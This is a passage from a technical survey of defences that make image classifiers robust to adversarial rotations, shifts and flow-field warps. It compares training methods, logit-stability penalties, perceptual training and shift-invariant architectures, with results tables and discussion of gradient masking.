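Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no change to training. The system makes several randomly warped copies of each input image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image size, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The network should classify most of the copies correctly, because the warps that fool it are often scattered among harmless ones.

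| Network | Unaltered, no vote | Unaltered, vote | Grid, no vote | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| MNIST, worst of 10, wider range | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random warps, wider range | 88.8 | 92.5 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, wider range | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

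Voting helps most when the network has already trained on warps. A network that hasn't will misclassify many of the copies, which is why the standard CIFAR-10 network lost 12 points on unaltered images. Voting can also warp an image further than the attacker could. If the attacker rotates a digit by 30 degrees, some copies will be up to 45 degrees from upright. This probably explains why voting hurt the standard MNIST network, and it would also explain why networks trained on the wider range gained more. On MNIST, the worst-of-10 network trained on 30 degrees lost 0.4 points from voting, while the one trained on 40 degrees gained 0.6.

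The 81.5% may be too low or too high, depending on how the attack handled the vote's randomness. Engstrom and colleagues don't report this or the number of copies. If the system drew fresh copies for each of the 775 warps, the attacker had 775 chances to benefit from an unlucky draw, and the true figure for an attacker with one attempt would be higher. If the search instead ran on the network alone, and the vote was tested only on the warps the search found, the attack wasn't aimed at the whole defence and the true figure could be lower. Some of the benefit is real in either case, since the vote also raised the network's accuracy on unaltered images by 2.4 points.

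### Penalising a change of answer

Worst-of-k training asks for the right label on a warped image. A defender can also ask for the same output on the warped image as on the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty for any difference:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x̃, y) + λ · D( f(x̃), f(x) )

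Here x is the original image, x̃ is a warped copy of it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In some versions the loss L uses the original image, or both. D measures how far apart the two outputs are. The version that usually worked best is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for class probabilities pᵢ on the warped image and qᵢ on the original is

D = Σ pᵢ · ln( pᵢ / qᵢ )

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the warped copy, with "dog" taking the rest. The network classifies both images correctly, but D is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, so training still pulls the two outputs together.

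Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same grid and limits as Engstrom and colleagues, and averaged the results over five training runs. Their gradient search starts at a random point and takes five steps on the angle and the two shifts.

| Warps used in training | Unaltered | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| One random warp | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| One random warp, with penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
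| Worst of 10, with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient search | 91.8 | 69.7 |
| Gradient search, with penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 |

Adding the penalty raised the grid accuracy of the network trained on single random warps by 15 points. That network then outperformed one trained without the penalty on the worst of 10 warps, and its training took a fraction of the computation. With the penalty in place, training on the worst of 20 warps instead of 10 raised grid accuracy by less than a point.

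Gradient search appears in the last row, which is surprising because it is so poor at finding damaging rotations. One network trained with it and a similar penalty scored 88.2% when Yang and colleagues attacked it by gradient search and 77.7% under the grid. Gradient search can still be useful in training, because a training attack needs to supply a steady stream of warps that are harder than average, not find the worst one, and five steps up the gradient from a random start are usually enough.

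These gains mostly remain when the search covers more warps. When the grid grew from 775 warps to 7,500, the accuracy of an unpenalised worst-of-10 network fell from 70.4% to 68.3%, and that of a penalised one from 75.9% to 74.6%. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the penalised networks' results, but these networks stayed ahead over a wide range of λ values.

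They also prove that robustness to warps needn't reduce clean accuracy. The proof sorts images into sets, each holding versions of one picture that differ only by small warps, and assumes that an image's place within its set carries no information about its label. A classifier can then give the same answer for every image in a set without increasing its loss, and the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss.

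The sets must not overlap, which is a strong condition. A network that gave the same answer to any two images within 30 degrees of each other would have to treat an upright 6 the same as a 6 rotated by 30 degrees, that image the same as a 6 rotated by 60 degrees, and so on until it treated a 6 the same as a 9. The proof avoids this problem by grouping only images that occur in the data, whereas the training searches 30 degrees either side of every image. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

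The experimental results are consistent with the theorem where its conditions roughly hold. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the digits are naturally tilted by varying amounts. Penalised worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy on SVHN from 18.9% to 92.7% and clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.4%.

A network could give the same answer for an image and its rotated copy but base it on different parts of the scene, such as a motorcycle in one and the road beneath it in the other. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train the network to use the same parts as well as give the same answer. Their method divides an image into 16 regions and picks, one at a time, those that best support the network's answer, until the chosen regions are enough to support it by themselves. It then transforms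 the image and penalises the network if the same regions, in their new positions, don't support the answer better than the others at each step.

On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the overlap between the regions chosen before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on transformed ImageNet images rose by an average of only 0.55 points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another, while clean accuracy fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points. The second network did slightly worse on rotated images. The transformations came from a fixed list, such as rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees each way, rather than from an attacker, so the figures aren't robust accuracies. Making a network rely on the same evidence seems to be a separate problem from making it resist a warp chosen by an attacker. The additional penalty also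 doubled the training time per pass through the data.

### Training on flow fields

Random draws are no use for dense warps, since a random flow field mostly scrambles or blurs the image without pushing the network towards any particular error. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, therefore use gradients, with a fixed budget: no pixel of a CIFAR-10 image may take its value from more than 0.3 pixels away, about 1% of the image's width. Their attack starts from a random field within the budget and repeats three operations:

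1. Find, for each pixel, the direction of displacement that raises the loss fastest.
2. Change every displacement by the same length, each in its own direction.
3. Shorten any displacement that now exceeds 0.3 pixels.

The equal step lengths keep a few sensitive pixels from dominating the search. With five repetitions, each training step takes about six times the normal computation, about as much as worst-of-10 training. Zhang and Wang also trained for 300 passes through the data when they used warps, compared with 100 for noise alone.

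To train on noise as well, they write the attacked image as T(x; F) + δ, where F is the flow field that warps the image x and δ is the noise. Each attack step updates the flow, warps the image again, and then updates the noise. With this second update, a five-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as a normal training step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies against noise of up to 8/255, flow fields of up to 0.3 pixels, and both together, with 20 steps for each attack.

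| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Flow field | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Flow fields | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Both, five steps | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |
| Both, one step | 92.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

Flow-field training works against the attack it trains on and only modestly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Joint training with five steps more than doubled accuracy against the combined attack, but lowered it by 10 points against flow fields alone and by nearly 15 on unaltered images.

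The one-step version takes less computation and appears to avoid these losses, but part of its score is probably due to gradient masking. When Zhang and Wang gave the noise attack 100 steps instead of 20, the network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%, so 20 steps had been too few. They didn't repeat the flow-field attack with more steps, and the 68.0% may be too high for the same reason. The results for a simpler variant, which updated flow and noise from a single calculation, are more suspicious. It labelled 91.8% of unaltered images correctly but 95.5% of images with one-step noise, which means the noise was giving the network clues to the label.

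Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a larger set of CIFAR-10 networks, each on a single attack, and tested each against many others. The network trained on stAdv had 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.2% under stAdv with the usual cap of 0.05. Pixel attacks cut its accuracy to 5.5% with ℓ2 noise of size 0.5 and to 0.07% with ℓ∞ noise of 8/255.

Zhang and Wang's flow-trained network kept 18.7% accuracy under the same ℓ∞ budget. Their flow attack has no smoothness penalty, so its effect resembles pixel noise, as with the attack Sun and colleagues used, and training on it may have given the network some resistance to noise. Zhang and Wang also tested with a weaker noise attack than Dai and colleagues, who used one from AutoAttack.

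Dai and colleagues found that a network already trained on ℓ2 noise can gain resistance to stAdv through brief further training. Their network initially scored 69.7% against ℓ2 noise and 2.1% against stAdv. They gave it ten more passes through the data, each time using whichever of the two attacks had the higher loss. It then scored 57.1% against the noise and 58.7% against stAdv, with a union accuracy of 51.3%. Training on both attacks from the start gave a union accuracy of 51.7% but took 24 hours, compared with about 13 for the original and further training combined.

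Additional training has to keep including the old attack. When the ten additional passes used only stAdv, accuracy against ℓ2 noise dropped to 45.5%, and accuracy against stAdv was 4 points lower than when they used both attacks. Another ten passes on ℓ∞ noise alone then cut accuracy against stAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. Further training evidently overwrites resistance to warps as easily as Kamath and colleagues found it overwrites resistance to noise.

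### From one kind of warp to another

A defender can't train on every warp in advance, so it matters whether training on one kind also protects against others. stAdv and the elastic attack are a good test of this because both bend the image locally with a dense flow field. Dai and colleagues tested stAdv at 0.05 and the elastic attack at the medium strength of the ImageNet-UA benchmark. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks that were each trained on a single attack. It includes the kaleidoscope attack for comparison, which lays coloured shapes over the image instead of warping it.

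| Trained on | Unaltered | stAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 87.1 | 56.2 | 76.0 |
| Elastic | 94.1 | 7.5 | 79.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 85.5 | 6.3 | 51.0 |
| ℓ2 noise | 91.1 | 0.8 | 45.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | 96.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Training on stAdv protected against elastic warps nearly as well as training on elastic warps did, but training on elastic warps protected against stAdv barely better than training on ℓ∞ noise did.

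The range of warps each attack can make probably explains part of this. The elastic attack's filter rules out abrupt local shifts, so a network trained on that attack is never trained on them. Capped stAdv only penalises such shifts. If the final displacements are of similar size, stAdv can also produce most elastic warps, so a network trained on stAdv has been trained on similar ones.

The elastic training may also have been too weak. Dai and colleagues used ten steps for every attack during training, whereas Kang and colleagues had needed 30 for elastic warps. The elastic-trained network's high clean accuracy fits this explanation, since stronger adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy more. Training a network on a stronger elastic attack would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, stAdv is the better choice for a defender who can train against only one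 of the two attacks, although it lowers clean accuracy by 7 points.

Sehwag and colleagues measured transfer more broadly, across 24 transformations in five groups: geometric, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. The eight geometric transformations range from shifts and rotations to perspective and elastic warps. On ImageNet, training on one geometric transformation raised accuracy against that transformation by an average of 27.8 points, and against the other seven by 10 points. On the ten-class subset, the gains were 38.7 and 21 points. The researchers call this strong generalisation within a group, though on ImageNet only about a third of the benefit carried over. They found very little generalisation between groups, and training on transformations from the other four groups did not raise ImageNet accuracy against geometric attacks.

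Since so little carries over, the researchers trained one network on all 24 transformations, applying one at random to each image at each step. This needs no more computation than ordinary augmentation. The network averaged 50.0% accuracy under the 24 attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained without any augmentation, not even random crops. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 71.8% compared with 68.4%. Both gains would be smaller against a standard ImageNet network.

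Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the training objectives for different transformations don't conflict, and their results for noise and blur support this. Geometric attacks are an exception. The network trained on all 24 transformations gained 21.0 points against them, about 7 fewer than networks trained on each one separately. Each geometric transformation appears in only about one training image in 24, so the shortfall may come from too little training on these transformations rather than from a conflict. On the ten-class subset, adding ℓ∞ pixel noise to the mixture raised accuracy against that noise from 0% to 64% and lowered accuracy against the other transformations by only 1 to 5 points.

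## Keeping outputs stable under attacks not seen in training

An attack changes a network's label only if it moves the logits far enough for a wrong class to score higher than the right one. A defender who can't train on every warp can therefore try to make the logits steadier in general. Defenders hope that a network whose logits barely move under pixel noise will also be steadier under a warp not seen in training. Yang and colleagues' penalty did something similar for rotations and shifts, but they tested it on the same kind of warp they used in training.

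### What the theorem bounds

Theorem 3.1 of Dai and colleagues (2025) compares one network's loss under two attacks. Write h(x) for the list of logits the network gives image x, and C₁(x) and C₂(x) for the sets of images that the two attacks can make from x. L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the attacks, with L₁ the larger. For n images drawn at random, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

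L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σ [ max over x′ in C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ + max over x′ in C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖ ] + D

D = M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

The double bars mean Euclidean length. M₁ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the logits change, which is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. M₂ is the largest value the loss can take. D accounts for the random choice of images, and is about 1.4% of M₂ for 10,000 images and ρ = 5%.

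The proof uses the triangle inequality. The two attacks turn the same original into two images, whose losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most the distance from the first image's logits to the original's, plus the distance from the original's logits to the second image's. These two distances are the terms in the brackets.

Training against one attack directly reduces only that attack's term in the bound, leaving the unseen attack's term in place. Suppose noise moves the logits by 1 on average, and stAdv, which wasn't used in training, moves them by 5. Ignoring D, the loss under stAdv can exceed the loss under noise by up to √2 × 6, or about 8.5. If training cuts the effect of noise to 0.2, the bound falls only to about 7.4.

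The noise term isn't needed if the attacker may leave an image unaltered, because the loss under noise is then at least the loss on clean images. The gap in loss between stAdv and noise is therefore no larger than the gap between stAdv and clean images, which is at most √2 × 5, or about 7.1, however much noise moves the logits. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to expect steadier logits under noise to help against warps. A small gap also doesn't mean a low loss, since a network that gives every image the same logits has no gap but can't tell images apart.

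### The missing link between attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, had earlier stated the missing link as an explicit assumption. They define a network's variation under an attack, V, as the greatest distance between the logits of any two images that the attack can make from one original, averaged over the originals. They then assume that an "expansion function" s limits the variation under the unseen attack:

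V(h, unseen attack) ≤ s( V(h, known attack) )

The same function s must work for every network that training could produce, and s must shrink to zero as the variation under the known attack does. If such a function exists, making the logits vary less under the known attack lowers an upper bound on the loss under the unseen attack.

Dai and colleagues (2022) prove that an expansion function exists between pixel attacks with different norms if the logits are a linear function of the pixels that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. The logits' response to large changes can then be roughly estimated from their response to small changes in every direction. The proof doesn't cover warps or ordinary neural networks, for which they estimated the expansion function from measurements on hundreds of saved networks.

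The estimates were loose. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 noise with a penalty on variation, the predicted limit on the loss under stAdv was 4.88, and the measured loss was 2.10. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of about 2.30, so the limit is too high to be useful for judging accuracy. The estimate is also unreliable as a limit, because for the same network under stronger ℓ2 noise it was 1.16 and the measured loss was 1.51.

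Dai and colleagues (2025) provide more direct support. They trained networks further on ℓ2 noise and stAdv, and tracked how far the two attacks moved the logits and how much they raised the loss. The two measures rose together, and both were lower with a penalty. But these networks were training on stAdv at the time, so the result doesn't show that a penalty on noise alone keeps the logits stable under warps.

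### Three kinds of penalty

All the methods add a penalty R to the usual adversarial training loss L and minimise L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For m training images, the choices are:

- adversarial ℓ2: R = (1/m) Σ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖
- variation: R = (1/m) Σ max over x′ and x″ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖
- random noise: R = (1/m) Σ ‖h(xᵢ + r) − h(xᵢ)‖, with r drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution

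The "ℓ2" in the first name refers to the distance between logits. The attack that defines C can be ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise or a warp.

The first two penalties are closely related, since variation is always between one and two times the adversarial ℓ2 penalty. For example, if an attack can push the logits 3 units in one direction or 3 units in the opposite direction, the adversarial ℓ2 penalty is 3 and the variation penalty is 6. Neither penalty uses the correct label, so the image that moves the logits furthest may not be the one that raises the loss most. Finding the former therefore requires an additional search, which Dai and colleagues (2025) cut to a single gradient step and which using random noise avoids entirely.

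### Results under stAdv

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ℓ2 noise of size 0.5, and it had 2.1% accuracy against stAdv with the usual cap of 0.05. Adding the adversarial ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 to the same training raised this to 48.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and accuracy under ℓ2 noise stayed at about 70%.

The gain depends heavily on how strong the penalty is. The first four rows of this table come from a separate set of networks, so the starting point differs slightly.

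| λ | Unaltered | ℓ2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.4 | 69.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 70.3 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 |

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, accuracy under stAdv rises by 31 points while clean accuracy hardly changes. These results justify a harder test of the defence.

The gain also varies between datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the accuracy of a network trained on ℓ2 noise from 10.7% to 28.2% under stAdv. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy only from 4.2% to 6.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 4 points. The penalty made almost no difference to an ImageNette network trained on ℓ∞ noise, but that network's accuracy under stAdv was already 61.3% without it.

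Variation regularisation had produced similar results in 2022. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 noise, it raised the share of images that withstood both stAdv and the noise from 0.8% to 34.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 3 points. With ℓ∞ noise and a larger network, this share rose from 2.3% to 25.3%, but clean accuracy fell by 13 points.

For networks trained on ℓ∞ noise, uniform random noise raised accuracy under stAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%, while the adversarial ℓ2 penalty at λ = 0.5 raised it to only 19.5%. But random noise also lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 51.0% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. The adversarial penalty left ℓ∞ accuracy unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. Since the penalties had different strengths, these figures don't show which works better for the same loss of accuracy elsewhere.

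Accuracy under elastic warps changed much less. At λ = 0.5, the adversarial ℓ2 penalty raised it from 45.1% to 48.8% for networks trained on ℓ2 noise and lowered it from 51.0% to 49.8% for those trained on ℓ∞ noise. If the penalty made logits steadier under smooth warps in general, elastic accuracy should have risen more clearly.

### Could gradient masking explain the gain?

Dai and colleagues (2025) ran stAdv for only 20 steps in their tests, so a stronger search could reduce the 48.2%.

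Penalties on logits have previously made networks seem more robust than they were. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give an image and its attacked copy similar logits, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then used a targeted attack to reduce the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6%.

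*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018) tested logit pairing combined with adversarial training, the case closest to the adversarial ℓ2 penalty. Under a 10-step pixel attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.0% for the combination and 16.0% for adversarial training alone. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 6.4% and 6.7% respectively. The penalties could fill the loss surface with separate peaks, where a short gradient search gets stuck. Some of the robustness can still be real. On MNIST, logit pairing without the usual adversarial training loss kept 88.9% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network.

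stAdv also has a weakness of its own. It minimises a gap between logits plus a smoothness penalty with a fixed weight. If a network divides all its logits by ten, every label stays the same, but the logit gap counts for a tenth as much against the smoothness penalty. The attack may then settle for a gentler warp that fails to fool the network. A penalty on distances between logits encourages this kind of shrinking. The 2022 results are consistent with it: a network with variation regularisation had a higher loss under its training attack than one without (1.26 compared with 0.93), although such networks were usually about as accurate under that attack. A higher loss at the same accuracy suggests less confident outputs, and so smaller differences between logits.

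The published scores are a further reason for doubt. Dai and colleagues (2025) list a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise with λ = 0.5 in two places. The two entries are almost certainly the same network, because both have a clean accuracy of 83.18% and their accuracies under ℓ∞ noise differ by 0.02 points. But accuracy under stAdv is 34.8% in one entry and 19.5% in the other. If both tests used the same budget, the network's worst-case accuracy is at most 19.5%, so a single run of the attack can overstate it by at least 15.3 points.

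Accuracy under stAdv also varied erratically for networks trained on elastic warps. As λ rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it went from 7.5% to 51.4%, 17.6% and 40.1%. Such jumps could come from chance differences between training runs or from an attack that sometimes gets stuck.

The best evidence of a real benefit is that, in the main experiment, the penalty raised accuracy under ℓ∞ pixel noise, which the network hadn't trained on, from 28.4% to 34.0%. That test used the full AutoAttack suite, which includes one attack that needs no gradients. The penalty therefore seems to give a modest gain against one unseen attack, but the much larger gain under stAdv could still be partly or mostly gradient masking. An evaluator could settle this by running stAdv with hundreds of steps and several restarts, rescaling the logits before the attack, and comparing the result with a query-only attack such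 as STBA.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training takes a different approach. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, who introduced it in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the pixel budget with a learned distance called LPIPS. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Pass the image through a neural network and record the values that each layer produces.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of values to length 1.
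3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list, φ(x).

The distance between two images is then d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖. With values from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers noticed the change. Equally visible warps and noise have very different pixel distances but similar LPIPS distances, so one LPIPS budget can include both.

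The main attack, called LPA, searches for an image x′ that maximises

( highest wrong logit − correct logit ) − κ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε )

where ε is the budget and κ is the cost of exceeding it. The attack changes pixel values directly, with no flow field, but any warped image is also a set of pixel values, so LPA can reach it if the LPIPS distance is small enough. For tests, the attacker tries several values of κ and pulls the final image back within the budget. Training uses a faster version that skips both operations and so sometimes exceeds the budget.

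The researchers trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one using distances measured with AlexNet and the other using distances measured with its own layers during training. The table compares them with networks trained on specific attacks, using an ℓ2 budget of 1. "Union" counts images that withstood all four attacks (ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, stAdv and recolouring).

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 noise | stAdv | Union | LPA |
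|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 85.0 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, worst for each image | 84.0 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own layers | 82.4 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The AlexNet version did better under stAdv than a network trained on stAdv. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network trained on stAdv did better, scoring 65.3% against 51.3% and 39.0% for the two perceptual versions. Both perceptual versions still scored far above a network trained on ℓ2 noise, which reached 22.8%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 73% to 76%, compared with 89% for an ordinary network.

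The protection depends on a large budget. Dai and colleagues (2022) halved the LPIPS budget from 1 to 0.5 for the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 86.6%, but accuracy under stAdv fell from 64.5% to 5.8%. Adding variation regularisation at the smaller budget raised stAdv accuracy to 44.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. But half that regularisation strength gave just 9.4% under stAdv, and the stronger setting also lowered accuracy under both kinds of pixel noise by about 7 points. The sudden jump from 9.4% to 44.9% warrants the same caution as the one at λ = 1 in the later work.

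stAdv also isn't entirely new to a perceptually trained network. On ImageNet-100, LPA fooled the network on nearly every image that stAdv did, and Dai and colleagues (2022) point out that the LPIPS budget already contains much of what the supposedly unseen attacks can do. Perceptual training thus relies less on robustness carrying over to new attacks than on making the training set of attacks very wide.

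This breadth of protection has limits, since any learned distance misjudges some changes to an image. *R-LPIPS* (2023) measured distances with a version of LPIPS trained to be harder to fool. Attacks limited by the new distance greatly reduced the accuracy of a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network that had been relatively robust to attacks limited by the original LPIPS. Other defences against unseen attacks may also do better. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) report in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that cleaning the image first gives gains of up to 36 points over adversarial training methods of this kind.

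### Learning new attacks in sequence

A defender may also learn of an attack after putting a network into use. Dai and colleagues (2025) model this with a sequence of four attacks on CIFAR-10: ℓ2 noise, stAdv, ℓ∞ noise and recolouring. They train the network fully on the first attack, then for ten more passes through the data each time a new attack appears.

They compare three ways of choosing attacks for the additional passes. "Newest only" trains on the latest attack alone. "Worst known" runs every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging one. "Sampled" draws one known attack for each batch of images, choosing attacks with higher recent losses more often. The table gives accuracy under stAdv after each stage and shows the effect of adding the adversarial ℓ2 penalty to newest-only and sampled training.

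| Latest attack learned | Newest only | Newest only, penalty | Sampled | Sampled, penalty | Worst known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 2.1 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| stAdv | 54.5 | 61.5 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 11.2 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
| Recolouring | 3.9 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 58.5 | 57.5 |

Training on ℓ∞ noise alone removed most of the network's resistance to stAdv without the penalty, but with it, accuracy against stAdv fell only from 61.5% to 47.3%. The penalised network had almost the same accuracy before it trained on stAdv, so the penalty may have preserved little of what the network learned from the warps.

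Keeping the old attacks in training preserved robustness to them better than the penalty did. At the end of the sequence, accuracy under stAdv was 44.8% after sampled training without the penalty and 25.8% after newest-only training with it. Sampled training with the penalty reached a union accuracy of 34.9% over the four attacks after about 27 hours of training. Worst-known training without the penalty took about as long and reached 36.0%. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% but took more than twice as long. These comparisons all use the 20-step stAdv test, so masking could inflate the penalised scores here too.

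The pattern was different on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty to sampled training lowered the final accuracy under stAdv from 19.8% to 10.9%. On ImageNette, training on ℓ∞ noise alone raised accuracy under stAdv from 68.3% to 73.1% even without the penalty, probably because ℓ∞ training already protects against stAdv on that dataset. Random-noise penalties had helped in the first round of training but usually lowered union accuracy in the additional passes.

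Later work has looked for better ways to choose the next attack to train on. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which each kind of attack has an unknown reward, the overall gain in robustness from training on it. The method balances attacks that have produced large gains against those it has tried less often. The gains change as the network learns, and training on one attack can raise or lower robustness to the others without the trainer observing it, as happened to stAdv in the sequence above. *Learning to Verify* (2026) instead tries to detect attacked images when they arrive, partly because adversarial training may protect less well against attacks that differ from those used in training.

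## Networks built to be invariant or equivariant to movement

If a network's design makes its output independent of an object's position, it doesn't need to learn this invariance from shifted training images. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over every position, so shifting the image by one pixel shifts the layer's output by one pixel. This property is called equivariance. If a network used only such layers and then averaged each filter's output over all positions (global average pooling), the averaging would remove the information about position and the result would be invariant. In practice, this invariance breaks down because convolutional networks discard values between layers, pad the image's borders and sometimes end in layers that depend on position.

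### Why a one-pixel shift changes the output

Most convolutional networks shrink their outputs from layer to layer, often by keeping only every second value. Suppose a filter outputs 4 at a bright dot and 0 everywhere else. In a row of eight outputs, the network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh.

| Case | Filter output | Values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 | 4 |
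| Shifted by one pixel | 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Original, blurred first | 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 |
| Shifted, blurred first | 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |

Without blurring, the dot vanishes when it moves by one pixel and comes back when it moves by two. Each layer that reduces the resolution multiplies this effect. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* reports a total reduction by a factor of 60 for one ImageNet network, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600. For classifiers trained on the early layers of three networks, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the share rose for classifiers trained on deeper layers.

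Blurring works here because it removes detail too fine for the remaining values to capture. The sampling theorem from signal processing requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest ripple in the signal. But the next layer can make the result depend on the shift again. If it subtracts 1 from each value and replaces negative results with 0, the blurred original becomes 0 1 0 0, with a sum of 1, and the shifted version becomes all zeros. A network therefore has to control the fine detail that steps like this create, as well as blur before it discards values.

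Borders cause a separate problem because filters near the edge reach past the image. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which reveal where the edge is. Older designs also end with a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each feature at each position, so a wheel on the left of the picture affects the output differently from the same wheel on the right.

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) removed this last dependence from VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. One version replaced the dense layers with global average pooling and a small output layer, and another also averaged the features at several earlier stages. They trained the networks on 160 ImageNet classes and shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the borders with repeated copies of the image.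 Shifting lowered the original network's accuracy by an average of 9 points, and that of the two modified versions by 6 and 5 points. The modified versions had about 98% and 96% fewer trainable parameters, respectively, than the original.

The remaining loss rose and fell regularly with the size of the shift. In a small test on handwritten digits, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dipped in between, just as the dot in the table vanishes and returns.

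The gains didn't extend to rotation or shrinking. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated images by up to 20 degrees, the original network stayed above 62% accuracy, and the version with averaging at several stages did worst. The original also handled shrunken images slightly better. Averaging discards a feature's position, but a filter tuned to vertical edges still responds only weakly when those edges are tilted. All these figures are averages over a set of shifts or angles, so they don't measure how often an attacker could find a damaging shift or angle.

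### Exact invariance and its limits

Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) chooses which values a layer keeps based on the image. In the unblurred example, it would compare the odd-numbered positions with the even-numbered ones and keep the set with the larger values, so the original and shifted rows would both give 0 4 0 0. APS makes a network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts if they are cyclic, meaning that columns pushed off one side reappear on the other.

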